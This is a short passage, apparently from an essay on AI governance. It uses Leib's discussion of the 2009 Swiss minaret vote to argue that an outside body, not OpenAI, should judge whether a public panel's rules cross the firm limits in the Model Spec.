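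Someone still has to set the limits and interpret them. Leib discusses the 2009 Swiss vote to ban new minarets and argues that a judge or some other institution must be able to intervene when democratic decisions go wrong. OpenAI itself sets the firm limits in its Model Spec. A developer that also judges whether a panel's rule crosses those limits can overrule any vote it dislikes, so Leib's argument favours giving that judgement to an outside body.
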